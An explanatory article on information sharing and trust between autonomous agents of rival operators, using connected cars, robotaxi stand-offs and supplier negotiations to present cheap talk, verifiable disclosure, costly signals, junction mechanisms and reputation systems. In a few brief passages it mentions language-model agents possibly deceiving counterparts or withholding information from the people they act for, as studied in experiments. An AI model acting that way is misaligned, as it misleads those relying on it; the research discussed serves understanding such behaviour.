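# How Autonomous Systems from Different Operators Share Information and Establish Trust

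## What a vehicle tells a stranger, and why trust is hard

An autonomous system, or *agent*, is a machine or program that chooses its own actions on somebody's behalf, such as a driverless taxi, a delivery robot or software that negotiates a purchase. Its *operator* is the firm or person that it acts for and that answers for it. An operator can pool what its own agents know, but when agents from different operators deal with each other, each has to decide what to disclose and how far to rely on what it receives. Game theorists, traffic engineers and computer security researchers have studied this problem for decades, and researchers who work on language models (the text-generating systems that now act for firms and individuals) have recently joined them. To any agent, a *stranger* is another operator's agent that it has not dealt with before. The agent that discloses something is the *sender*,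 and the agent that decides whether to act on it is the *receiver*.

### Two cars and a blocked road

Car A belongs to operator X, and car B belongs to a rival, operator Y. The cars have had no previous contact and are heading for the same stretch of road. Only A has information about whether something blocks the road further on, and it can send B a short radio message.

If the road really is blocked and A reports it, the message costs A nothing and spares B a delay. Now suppose the road is clear and A reports a blockage anyway. If B believes the message, B takes a detour and loses 5 minutes, while A gets an emptier road and saves 2. Together the cars are 3 minutes worse off, but X does not pay for Y's minutes. (The numbers are illustrative. "Believes" means only that B's software plans its route as though the message were true, and a "lie" is a report that contradicts A's own data, whether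 an engineer wrote that rule or training rewarded shorter trips.)

Lin, Kraus and Shavitt (2007), in *On the Benefits of Cheating by Self-Interested Agents in Vehicular Networks*, simulated a city centre of 50 junctions and 150 roads where some cars exchanged traffic reports. A cheating car reported heavy traffic on every road it had yet to drive. A lone cheat shortened its journey by about 2 percent, but the gain disappeared when there were 16 cheats. The harm to others could be much larger. When six cheats shared a route that included a partly blocked road, honest cars that relied on the reports and drove the same route took nearly three times as long in the worst round as they did without the lies.

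A car can also falsely report that a congested road is clear. Koster, Bazzan and Tettamanzi describe a driver who knows that the highway is congested and does best by convincing everyone else that it is clear, so that they stay off the alternative road. Lin and colleagues reasonably thought this less likely to work than a false report of congestion, because cars that believe the lie drive into the jam and report it. Cars that believe a false report of congestion avoid the road, so they don't see that it is clear.

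True warnings are harmless between two cars, but across a whole population of drivers, accidents can increase as more cars get the radios that receive them. *Adverse Effects of V2V Adoption on Road Safety* (Liu, Brown and Paarporn, 2026) models roads on which only some drivers have vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radio and every warning is true. An equipped driver who receives no warning infers that the road is probably safe and takes more risks. With the paper's illustrative parameters, half the drivers equipped, and 35 percent of detected accidents displayed, an unequipped driver becomes careful once the chance of an accident reaches about 23 percent, while an equipped driver who has received no warning does so only at about 28 percent. The paper also proves that the effect disappears if the system adjusts how often it displays warnings to the share of equipped cars. In its example, the best policy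 is to display no warnings while few cars have the radio and all of them once enough do.

### A's decision and B's decision

Besides sending a true or false report about the road, A can stay silent. *Vcash* (2019), a proposal for a reputation scheme among connected vehicles, calls this the "selfish mode" and explains that sensing the road well costs money, so an owner has a motive to switch the sensing off and rely on other cars' reports. The network loses very little if one car does this, but if they all do, there are no reports to rely on.

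A could also disclose its own route or its passenger's destination. The route helps B predict where A will be. It also hints at whether A has a reason to lie, since a car that plans to use a road gains if others believe it is blocked. But the same route data, collected over months, would show operator Y where X finds its customers. Disclosing the destination is worse, because it could reveal which clinic A's passenger is visiting, and B hardly ever needs to know that to predict what A will do in the next few seconds.

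Researchers have looked for information a car can share with little disadvantage to itself. *Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (Loke, 2017) reviews the possibilities, from standard messages that give a car's position and movement to shared routes and negotiated right of way. In one parking scheme in the review, each car passes on only the information it has no use for itself. There is a reason to limit sharing in this way. In another simulation that Loke cites, sharing information about free spaces barely shortened the search for parking and sometimes lengthened it. Cars that also told each other where they intended to park, and negotiated over conflicts, cut the time it took to park by up to 25 percent.

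B can believe the warning, check it or ignore it. Suppose the detour saves B 20 minutes if the road is blocked and wastes 5 if it is clear. B should then take the detour whenever it puts the chance that the warning is true above one in five. If the detour would save only 5 minutes, that chance must be above one in two. Checking the warning can be better than simply believing or ignoring it, but it takes time, and it can't help once B has passed the last turning before the blockage.

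Lin and colleagues analyzed what happens when some cars lie about traffic and receivers cannot tell them from honest cars. Honest cars discard any report of traffic heavier than a chosen cut-off. Liars then report traffic just below the cut-off, honest cars lower it, and liars adjust their reports again. This stops only when honest cars discard every report of average or heavier traffic. Liars then gain nothing, but honest cars also lose the true warnings that were the reason for sharing reports. The analysis assumes there is no reputation system or way to detect lies, so it is best read as a description of what those tools have to prevent.

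### Where the interests agree and where they part

When vehicles from two operators share a road, neither operator wants a crash. Each has good reason to report its vehicle's position, speed and braking truthfully, because false data could lead the other operator's vehicle to hit its own. The incentive to be truthful is weaker when the vehicles compete for road space, because only one of them can take a given gap in traffic.

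Rival robotaxis already meet in this way. In October 2026 a Waymo, an Amazon Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab blocked one another on a street in Austin, Texas. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) called it the first three-way showdown on film. According to *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (快科技, 2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report that drew on the account of the person filming, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to back out of the way, but neither move broke the deadlock. The report attributes the deadlock to cars of different brands having no way to communicate or coordinate. In early November, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reported another stand-off, which began when a Waymo turned into the wrong lane. A radio link might have helped in both cases, but it would not have settled which car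 should give way.

Trade secrets also discourage operators from sharing. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve employees of driverless-car companies about crash and near-crash records. These records contain knowledge about the machine-learning models and infrastructure a company uses to improve its cars, and the interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge to keep private. The finding applies more to detailed exchanges, such as raw sensor recordings, than to a one-line warning like "road blocked", because stored data sets expose far more. Privacy is a further problem that no agreement between X and Y can solve, because the passenger whose movements A would reveal has no say in either company's decision.

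### Four questions about one message

When vehicle B receives the message "road blocked ahead", it can try to check who sent the message, how that sender behaved before, whether the claim is true, and what program produced it. Engineers have a different tool for each check, and it is easy to mistake a good result from one for a result from another.

B can check who sent a message using a *digital signature* and a *certificate*. A holds a secret number, its private key, and uses it with the message to compute a short code, the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, and changing a single character makes the check fail. The signature does not show whose key it is, so B also needs a certificate, a statement signed by an authority that the key belongs to an approved party. Vehicle certificate systems issue these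 to cars. *Authentication* means proving that a message comes from the holder of a given credential. A's false report still passes this check, because A is a real car with a valid certificate. Security researchers call a sender with valid credentials that makes false reports an *insider*.

*Reputation* is a shared record of how a party has behaved before. It requires an identity that lasts from one encounter to the next. Agent registries try to provide this for software, but a passenger may not want their car to have a lasting identity, because it could be used to track them.

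*Verification* means checking the claim itself. B can look with its own cameras or, as *Vcash* proposes, compare A's report with those of other cars, since an obstacle is likely to be real if several cars report it independently. On an empty road at night, there may be no other reports. *Data-centric Misbehavior Detection in VANETs* (Ruj, Cavenaghi and colleagues, 2011) argues that vehicles mostly send wrong information for their owners' selfish reasons, such as getting a lane to themselves, and that detecting the false information therefore matters more than identifying the culprit. Its algorithms monitor what a sender does after its alert. In the example, A would reveal that its alert was false by driving down the road it had just reported as blocked, though B may already be on the detour by then.

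*Attestation* lets B check which program A is running. Special hardware in A, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), can run software so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it, and can sign a statement identifying that software. B would learn, for example, that A runs an unmodified release of X's driving program. This rules out an owner who has altered the program, but X could still have written the release to send misleading reports, or the program could have misread a shadow in a camera image as a fallen tree. "Attestation" is also used more loosely for any signed statement that vouches for something, so it helps to check who signed what.

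B still has to make its own decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for how AI agents should hand tasks to one another, distinguishes reputation from trust. Reputation is "the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability". Trust is a private threshold that the party relying on the agent sets for each context. An agent with an excellent reputation can still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes task.

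The two cars show why the distinction matters. Suppose A's record is public and 90 percent of its past hazard reports were true. If that record is a fair guide to today's message, it easily justifies a detour, whether B requires a one-in-five or a one-in-two chance that the report is true. B stands to lose much more by swerving into the oncoming lane on A's word alone, so Y might reasonably require a far higher probability for that, even though A's record is the same. The paper also describes trust as a degree of belief, but strictly that belief is a separate quantity, which B forms partly from reputation and compares with a threshold. Below, *trust* means the result of that comparison, B's choice to rely on a party or a message without checking it in full.

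### A supplier's agent and a buyer's agent

Software agents face the same problem outside driving. CCTI, a British research centre for cryptographic trust infrastructure that was announced in November 2026, gives the example of a manufacturer whose agent is looking for a new supplier. A supplier's agent replies that its firm meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially stable. The two firms have no prior relationship, and the records behind all three claims are confidential.

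The buyer and the supplier would both benefit from a good contract, just as both cars benefit from not colliding, but they disagree over the price and over how much of its books the supplier must open to prove its claims. A signature would show that the claims come from the supplier, but not that they are true. The buyer's agent can take days to decide, while B has only seconds, but the agent may never see the accounts, whereas B will soon see the road for itself. Human auditors check such claims today, but CCTI considers them too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate in large numbers. It proposes using cryptography to prove that a claim is true without disclosing the records behind it. The centre presents this as a hypothesis and has only just begun to test it.

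An agent may also not fully serve its own side, a difficulty human buyers know well. Tomašev and colleagues connect this with the principal-agent problem in economics, in which someone who acts for another has their own motives and may withhold information. They argue that most present-day AI agents have no hidden agenda against their users, but expect this to change in markets where agents act for many different people and firms whose objectives the other side does not know. The *Scaling Trust programme thesis* from ARIA, the UK research agency that funds CCTI, also assumes many agents, each with private information and its own objectives.

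### What kinds of evidence exist

Theory shows what follows from stated incentives, and sometimes that a hoped-for result is impossible. It does not show that real operators have those incentives, and its conclusions can depend on a single equation. An earlier model by Gould and Brown averaged the number of reckless drivers over situations with and without a warning, then computed the risk from that average. Liu and colleagues built on this model but computed the risk in each situation before averaging. The two methods give different accident probabilities unless risk rises linearly with the number of reckless drivers. Several of the earlier conclusions still held after the correction.

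Simulations include details that simpler models leave out. In a simulation by Lin and colleagues, saboteurs who all lied about the same 13 main roads did far less damage than saboteurs who each lied about their own route, because the false reports were out of date by the time they reached the cars that might have acted on them. The researchers had expected the opposite. The size of such an effect depends on the simulated city and on how its cars behave. Tests with real vehicles can check parts of this, but they usually involve few cars and attacks that the testers chose.

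Controlled experiments with language-model agents let researchers control what each agent knows and who gains from a lie, then count how often agents disclose information, deceive others or check what they are told. These experiments are the best evidence on what causes those behaviors, but their results are specific to the models and instructions tested, and models change within months.

Systems in use show what operators will build and pay for, and where those systems fail. They rarely reveal successful lies, because a driver who took a needless detour seldom finds out. Interviews help explain why companies hold back information, but interviews with twelve employees cannot establish how common a motive is. Similarly, a video from Austin shows that a stand-off can happen, but not how often. ARIA is planning a test environment between the laboratory and the field. Its *Scaling Trust* programme,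 worth nearly £50 million, includes a physical arena where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy, trading, making payments and operating machines.

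## Theory: when a stranger's statement can be believed

Car B should take the detour if it puts the chance that A's warning is true above one in five. With a stranger, B has no record from which to estimate that chance. Game theory offers another route, which is to work out what A would gain by sending the same warning falsely. The main tool is the *equilibrium*: a way of sending messages and a way of responding to them such that neither side could do better by changing its own part alone. (To say that a car "prefers" something means only that its operator built it to pursue that outcome.)

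### Messages that cost nothing

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. In the blocked-road example, A saves 2 minutes when B leaves a clear road and loses nothing when B leaves a blocked one. A therefore does best to send the warning whether or not the road is blocked. B learns nothing from the warning and should act on what it already knew. *Signaling Games*, a survey by Sobel (2007), states more generally that cheap talk fails to inform the receiver if senders rank the receiver's actions in the same order whatever they know.

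Interests often overlap more than that. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of partial overlap. Suppose only A knows how congested the road is, x, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 (clear) to 1 (jammed). B chooses how far to go out of its way, y, also from 0 to 1. B's loss is (y − x)², so B does best with y = x. A's loss is (y − x − b)², where b is A's bias, or how much further A wants B to go out of its way than is best for B, because that leaves A more room.

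A cannot credibly report an exact figure in this game. If B took A's figure at face value, A would add b to it. If B subtracted b to compensate, A would add 2b. A can, however, credibly report which of several intervals x lies in, and B then responds with the middle of that interval.

To find the intervals, suppose one runs from r to s and the next from s to t. B's two responses are (r + s)/2 and (s + t)/2. When x is exactly s, A must do equally well with either message, or else A would switch messages for values of x just to one side of the boundary. A's ideal response at that point is s + b, which must therefore lie halfway between B's two responses:

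s + b = ½ [(r + s)/2 + (s + t)/2]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

t − s = (s − r) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one before it. Reports of light traffic can be fairly precise, while reports of heavy traffic are vague, because A exaggerates how heavy the traffic is.

When b is 0.12, each interval is 0.48 longer than the last. Three intervals would have lengths of ℓ, ℓ + 0.48 and ℓ + 0.96, which add up to more than 1 even if ℓ is zero. Two intervals fit, since ℓ + (ℓ + 0.48) = 1 gives ℓ = 0.26. A sends "light" when x is below 0.26 and "heavy" when x is above, and B responds with 0.13 or 0.63. At the boundary, A's ideal response is 0.26 + 0.12 = 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both of B's responses.

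A's reports also serve its interests when x is on either side of the cutoff. When x is 0.20, A's ideal is 0.32, which is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so even a selfish car reports "light". When x is 0.30, A's ideal is 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, so it reports "heavy" although the road is less than a third of the way to a jam. B is not fooled, because its response of 0.63 already allows for A reporting "heavy" at values this low.

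With N messages, the first interval has a positive length only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses this version of the model to test language models, and the first three columns below follow its calculations. The last column gives B's typical (root-mean-square) error, which would be 0.29 with no message.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Boundaries | B's typical error |
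|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |

The smaller b is, the more A can tell B and the more B can rely on it. When b is 0.25 or higher, only one message is left, so A can tell B nothing.

The vagueness hurts A as well. With b at 0.12, A's average loss is about 0.050, but it would be only 0.014 if B always knew x exactly. X would do better if it could bind A to exact reports in advance, because A has a reason to exaggerate only once it has seen the road. Repeated dealings can partly bind A to exact reports.

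Shared interests do not guarantee communication either. Even when b is zero, there is a *babbling* equilibrium, in which A sends noise and B ignores it. A has no reason to send a meaningful message unless B expects it to mean something. The central theorem about intervals holds, but its original proof contained incorrect statements. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies them and gives a correct proof.

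Sobel's survey describes two extensions that are useful on the road. The first, by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, concerns comparisons. Even if A cannot convince B that the bridge is badly congested, it may be able to tell B credibly that the bridge is worse than the tunnel. This requires, among other things, that A gains no more from keeping B off one than off the other, so it does not work if A is about to drive over the bridge. The second extension adds another informed sender. If two cars report x at the same moment, B can respond to a mismatch in a way that is bad for both. Honest reports from both can then be an equilibrium, provided their biases are small compared with the range of responses open to B.

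### False traffic reports among many cars

In the early model of selfish cars by Lin and colleagues, honest cars end up discarding every report of average or heavier traffic, which is close to babbling. The collapse goes this far because of the payoffs. When honest cars accept a lie, the liar gains more the further the lie is above the true average, and the honest cars lose the distance between the lie and their cut-off. Unlike A in the interval model, these liars never want the listener to believe a lower figure. Lin and colleagues chose the payoffs rather than deriving them from simulated journey times, so the collapse is a warning about one kind of incentive, not a forecast for city traffic.

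Their simulation had about 3,500 cars on the road at any moment. A fifth of all cars exchanged reports, and each car repeated the same trip over six rounds. Lying mostly failed to help in the first round, because the lies did not reach the cars already ahead of the liar on its route. With 32 liars on randomly chosen routes, honest cars that used the reports took about two and a half times as long as they would have without any lies. Cars with no radio took 25 percent longer. The liars themselves took 6 percent longer, so lying was a poor strategy once there were that many of them.

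Liars gain more when most cars are going the same way. *Using Trust and Possibilistic Reasoning to Deal with Untrustworthy Communication in VANETs* (Koster, Tettamanzi and colleagues, 2013) models commuters who choose between a freeway and a slower side road. VANETs are networks that passing cars form by radio. In the model, 4,000 cars could exchange reports, a fifth of them knew the state of the freeway, and 60 percent of the population was deceitful. Uninformed cars accepted the majority report. When the freeway was clear, false reports of congestion cut the liars' journey from 2.65 time units to 2.03 and raised the other cars' journey to 6.90. When it was congested, false reports that it was clear changed nothing, because the uninformed cars would have driven into the jam anyway.

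The researchers then let cars compare the first round of reports with what they saw on the first stretch of road. Because most reports had been false, the cars learned to lean towards the opposite of what they heard. The uninformed cars' journey times fell to 4.77 on the clear freeway, and from 20.64 to 14.31 on the congested one. Reports from a population that reliably lies are still informative, and the researchers point out that the hard case is when half the cars lie. But the model holds the share of liars fixed, whereas a liar that expected other cars to believe the opposite of its reports would do better to change what it reports.

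### Statements that come with proof

In cheap talk, A can send any message, regardless of what it has seen. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with *verifiable disclosure*, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A supplier's agent with an audit report is in this position if the buyer can rule out forgery. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that such senders may disclose everything, even though no rule requires it.

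Suppose a supplier's audited quality score is 1, 2, 3 or 4, with equal probability, and the buyer pays according to the score it expects. If every supplier stayed silent, the buyer would expect 2.5, so a supplier with a 4 does better by showing its audit. The average among silent suppliers is then 2, so a supplier with a 3 shows its audit too. That lowers the average to 1.5, so a supplier with a 2 does the same. Only suppliers with a 1 are left, so the buyer treats silence as a 1, a result economists call *unravelling*.

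The general proof is by induction from the top score down. Suppose every supplier that scores above k shows its audit, which is trivially true if k is the top score. Only suppliers with k or less can then be silent, so the buyer expects at most k from a silent supplier. Showing the audit earns a supplier with k exactly k, so it would stay silent only if the buyer expected exactly k from silence. But then every supplier with a lower score would also gain by staying silent, which would pull the buyer's expectation below k. The supplier with k therefore shows its audit, and the same argument applies to k − 1, down to the lowest score.

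This works only if evidence can prove the particular claim being made, which is not always possible. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove skill by playing well but cannot prove a lack of it, since anyone can play badly on purpose. Similarly, A may be able to use a camera image to prove that it saw a fallen tree, but it would struggle to prove that it had seen nothing.

Unravelling also fails if the sender might have no evidence. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lists this among the known obstacles. Suppose half of all suppliers have never had an audit, and the buyer cannot tell which. Suppliers with a 3 or a 4 still disclose, but those with a 1 or a 2 now stay silent, as the unaudited ones do. The average score among silent suppliers is about 2.17, so even a supplier with a 2 gains by staying silent. Similarly, when car A sends no warning, car B cannot tell whether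 A is withholding one or had no view of the road.

A supplier may also stay silent because disclosure would harm it too much. Suppose that showing the audit reveals its methods to rivals, a loss equivalent to 1.2 points. A supplier with a 2 would keep only 0.8 by disclosing, but would get 1 by staying silent, even if the receiver assumed the worst. Driverless-car companies risk this kind of loss when they disclose crash records, which contain trade secrets. Another obstacle is a naive receiver, who does not treat silence as bad news.

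Ali and colleagues focus on a different failure, in which the receiver uses the information against the sender. If a buyer's agent proves that its firm would pay up to £100, the seller can ask for £100. The buyer gains nothing from full disclosure, so there is no top type to start the unravelling. Partial disclosure can still help both sides. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between £0 and £100. A seller that knows nothing more does best to charge £50, and buyers with lower values go without. If those buyers prove only that their value is below £50, the seller does best to charge them £25. Those who value the product at £25 or more then buy it, and the seller earns more. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a wide range of outcomes is possible, from no disclosure to full disclosure, so theory alone cannot predict how much two negotiating agents will reveal.

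Unravelling also does not have to occur when the receiver has only a few possible actions. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a buyer takes the full package only if she expects quality of at least 0.75. In one case, sellers earn money only from the full package. Every seller above 0.5 can then make the same true statement, that quality is at least 0.5. The buyer expects 0.75 and buys the full package. A seller at 0.9 has no reason to prove more, so the buyer cannot tell it from a seller at 0.55. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium here, but not the only one. The example matters for vehicles because B often has only two options, taking the detour or staying on the road.

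### Signals that cost a liar more

A can also support its warning with an action that would leave A worse off if the warning were false. Suppose B sees A take the detour. If the road is blocked, A would have done this anyway. If the road is clear, A wastes 5 minutes (assuming its detour is as long as B's) and misses the 2-minute saving from driving on the emptied road. B can therefore believe the warning without having seen the blockage.

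Economists call such an action a *costly signal*. The signal must be less costly, relative to the gain from being believed, for a sender whose claim is true than for one whose claim is false. This requirement is known as the single-crossing condition. In the original example, by the economist Michael Spence, employers can infer ability from education if able people find it easier to acquire. A supplier's agent can signal reliability with a warranty. Suppose the agent promises to pay £100,000 if the parts fail. This costs a supplier with a 2 percent failure risk £2,000 on average, and one with a 30 percent risk £30,000. If the contract is worth £20,000, only the reliable supplier gains by making the promise.

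Signals can be wasteful, because in the standard model every sender except the lowest type puts more into signaling than it would if the receiver already knew the truth. This excess does not shrink as low types become rarer, which Sobel calls unreasonable. The receiver also has to know roughly how much a liar would lose by sending the signal. B can guess the length of A's detour, but a buyer may not know whether a supplier would still be solvent when the warranty came due.

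### Rules that make honesty pay at a junction

A roadside controller at a junction can set the rules of the exchange. Suppose it gives priority to cars whose passengers value their time most. Only the passengers know that value, so each car could gain priority by overstating it. *Pay for intersection priority* (Lin and Jabari, 2020) proposes that cars that gain time should pay those that lose it.

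The controller compares the current order of cars with a new one and multiplies each car's change in waiting time by its reported value of time. If the total improves, it adopts the new order. The payment is a quarter of the sum of the winners' gain and the losers' loss. Suppose the new order would save car 1 12 cents' worth of time and lose car 2 4 cents' worth. Car 1 goes first and pays car 2 (12 + 4)/4 = 4 cents, which leaves car 1 8 cents ahead and car 2 even. If a coin toss had decided between the two orders, car 1 would have gained 6 cents on average and car 2 would have lost 2, so each is 2 cents better off with the payment than with the toss.

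Lin and Jabari tested this in simulation on a four-way junction with three lanes on each approach. Passengers valued their time at 14.1 euros an hour on average, with wide variation, and each scenario included at least 54,000 arrivals. To test honesty, they let one car misreport its value while all the others told the truth, with traffic at 1,200 vehicles an hour. Without payments, that car always gained by exaggerating, but with payments it tended to lose by misreporting in either direction, because it either paid too much for priority or gave up priority for too little money.

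They also simulated a car that parks at the junction to collect payments from others. In every case, it earned less than the value of the time it lost. It blocked the cars behind it, the growing queue won priority more often, and the parked car then had to pay its share.

These results do not prove that honesty is always best. If car 1 knew that car 2 stood to lose 4 cents, it could report a gain of 5 cents, still go first, and pay 2.25 cents instead of 4. If car 2 knew that car 1 stood to gain 12 cents, it could claim a loss of 11 cents and collect 5.75 instead of 4. Reports stay close to the truth because cars do not know each other's values, so a car that misstates its own risks waiting when it would have done better to pay and go first, or the reverse. Two large fleets that meet at the same junctions every day might learn enough about each other to weaken that protection.

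A controller could also allocate passing times without using money. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2018) considers two cars that each have a preferred moment to cross. If the controller serves the earlier request first, a car can gain by requesting a time earlier than the one it wants. The paper therefore has each car report its earliest possible time and its preferred time, and a mechanism computes the best compromise it can reach. The paper presents this scheme as *strategy-proof*, meaning that no car can gain by misreporting.

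An example contradicts this. Suppose each car needs 4 seconds to cross, car 1 wants to start at second 10 and car 2 at second 11, and both can arrive much earlier. Ignoring a small safety margin, the scheme assigns them seconds 8.5 and 12.5, so each car starts 1.5 seconds from the time it wants. If car 2 falsely claims to want second 10.5, the scheme assigns seconds 8.25 and 12.25, and car 2 starts only 1.25 seconds from the time it really wants. The proof relies on the revelation principle, a theorem that converts an equilibrium into a rule under which honesty is optimal. That step works when each car's equilibrium action depends only on its own private information, but here the actions depend on both cars' times.

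A coin toss would be strategy-proof. The winner crosses at its preferred time, and the loser gets the free slot nearest its own preferred time. Neither car can gain by lying, because the controller uses each report only to give that car the best slot available. But the compromise is worse. In the example, the winner loses nothing and the loser is 3 seconds off, which doubles the total loss if losses grow with the square of the delay.

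An authority can fine liars if it can check their claims afterwards. *Signaling Game-based Misbehavior Inspection in V2I-enabled Highway Operations* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2018) models a highway where cars report by radio whether they are entitled to use faster toll lanes. (V2I stands for vehicle-to-infrastructure.) Drivers can forge reports and the authority can inspect cars, each at a cost. An inspection always exposes a false report.

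Fines reduce lying in this model but never eliminate it. If nobody lied, inspections would bring in no fines, the authority would stop inspecting, and lying would become worthwhile again. In equilibrium, there are just enough liars for an inspection to break even. With a $5 inspection and a $100 fine, liars make up 5 percent of the cars in the toll lanes. In the paper's example, these liars are about 2 percent of the drivers who should be in the free lanes, and the authority inspects only about 3 in every 1,000 toll-lane cars. Lying disappears only if forging the report costs more than the value of the time it saves, about $2.40 a trip.

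That result depends on the authority inspecting only when fines cover the cost. In the same example, forging a report costs 50 cents. If the authority committed to inspecting about 2 percent of toll-lane cars, whether or not it caught anyone, the expected fine would be about $2, enough to remove the gain from lying. It would then collect no fines, so it would have to pay for the inspections some other way.

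### What each side has to know about the other

Most of these models assume that every party calculates its best choice correctly and knows what the others want. In the interval model, B does not know x, but it knows b exactly, and A knows that B knows b. Cars from different operators are unlikely to meet that condition, since Y can only guess how X has set up its cars.

B can underreact or overreact to A's messages, depending on whether it overestimates or underestimates A's bias. Suppose B assumes a bias of 0.12 when A's bias is zero. B responds to "light" with 0.13 and to "heavy" with 0.63, and A sends whichever message brings B's response closer to x, switching from "light" to "heavy" at 0.38. The average value of x is then 0.19 after "light" and 0.69 after "heavy", so B underreacts by 0.06 on average. Suppose instead that B assumes A is unbiased and accepts exact figures, when A's bias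 is 0.12. A adds 0.12 to every figure it can, and B overreacts by the amount added.

Unravelling works only if the buyer knows whether the supplier wants to raise or lower the buyer's estimate, and draws the right conclusion from silence. In the inspection model, the drivers and the authority know all the costs and fines, and the only secret is which lanes a driver may use. Lin and colleagues assume less knowledge about individuals. Their honest cars cannot tell who is lying, but they know that liars exist and what liars want. Software may not behave as these models predict, and language models playing the interval game reveal far more than they would in equilibrium. A strategy-proof rule such as the coin toss requires much less knowledge, because a car can report truthfully without knowing anything about the other car's aims, or even whether that car is behaving rationally.

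## Theory: how reputation works and how new identities defeat it

If cars A and B never meet again, A loses nothing by sending B a false warning. If they do meet again, B can stop believing A and stop doing it favors. Suppose the lie still saves A 2 minutes, and B's trust is worth 1 minute to A at every later meeting. Let p be the chance, after each meeting, that there will be another. A can then expect p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p) later meetings, and lying costs it 1 minute at each. Honesty therefore pays if

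p/(1 − p) ≥ 2, which means p ≥ 2/3

At exactly 2/3, A expects two more meetings, which together cost it the 2 minutes it gained.

This assumes that B always discovers the lie. If B finds out only one time in ten, A must expect 20 later meetings rather than two, so p has to be at least 20/21, or about 95 percent. The lower discovery rate is probably closer to conditions on the road, where few lies are discovered.

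### Who remembers and who takes the blame

Two cars in a big city rarely have close to a two-thirds chance of meeting again, but their operators can make up for this by sharing memories. Suppose operator Y has 1,000 cars, and A is equally likely to meet any of them. If only the car that A deceived remembers the lie, A suffers for it in an average of one in every 1,000 later meetings with Y's cars, so it would have to expect 2,000 such meetings for honesty to benefit it. If Y's cars pool their memories, two meetings are enough. In the lecture slides *Network Economics*, Loiseau (2016) makes a similar comparison for players who meet a random partner in each round. With a shared record, they need to value the next round only half as much as the present one, however many players there are. Without one, the required value approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

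Y can also hold operator X responsible for what A does. If A lies, X then loses a minute whenever any of its cars meets any of Y's, and two fleets in the same city may meet thousands of times a day. It no longer matters whether A is about to leave the road. X's possible gains also grow, because all its cars can run the same dishonest software. If Y notices only after 500 lies, X has gained 1,000 minutes, so honesty is the better choice only if X expects at least 1,000 more meetings. X can easily expect that many unless it is about to leave the city. Blaming the operator makes sense for lies that come from its software, but a fault in one car, such as a broken camera, would show up sooner in a record for that car.

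The record can be simple. In some theories of reputation, B has to know whether A's past bad behavior was justified, which depends on how A's partners had behaved, and their partners before them. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) shows that strangers can sustain cooperation when each sees only a record of the other's own past actions. But A must not be able to edit its own record. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studies players who can erase entries about themselves. If they stay in the community long enough, and selfish behavior always benefits a player more than cooperating in a single encounter, they almost always behave selfishly in every equilibrium. A long future keeps A honest in the two-car example, but it does not keep these players honest.

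### From a record to a probability

B needs to turn A's record into a probability that it can compare with its threshold for taking the detour. A common formula is the *beta reputation* score:

(good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

Here "good" and "bad" count the sender's past true and false reports. The score is the chance that the next report is true, if B began by treating every possible rate of honesty from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes B's beliefs about that rate. Eight good reports and no bad ones give a score of 9/10, or 0.90. One bad report then lowers the score to 9/11, or 0.82. A new identity starts at 1/2, or 0.50.

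That starting score is well above the one in five that B needs to take the detour, so B would believe a car with no record, and would believe every lie from a car that used a new name each time. Any car with more bad reports than good ones scores below 0.50 and can raise its score by changing its name, a trick known as *whitewashing*.

A registry can respond by giving newcomers a lower starting score. If the 2 in the formula becomes a 10, a new car starts at 0.10 and needs two true reports to rise above 0.20. But B then ignores the first two true warnings from every honest newcomer.

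### Newcomers pay for cheap names

Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that some loss of this kind is unavoidable when participants can freely change names. In their model, players meet a random partner in each round. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who cheat get 0. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim loses 1. After each round, a fixed share of players leaves and newcomers replace them. If nobody can change names, players can refuse to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the last round, and deliberate cheating disappears, but if players can change names freely, a cheater can return under a new name and pass as a newcomer.

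The solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating even though established players sometimes cheat them. This gives established players a reason to keep their names. If a tenth of the players in a large group leave after each round and mistakes are rare, the paper's formula implies that established players have to cheat about 58 percent of the newcomers they meet. The average payoff is then about 5 percent lower than under full cooperation. If a fifth leave after each round, it is about 11 percent lower.

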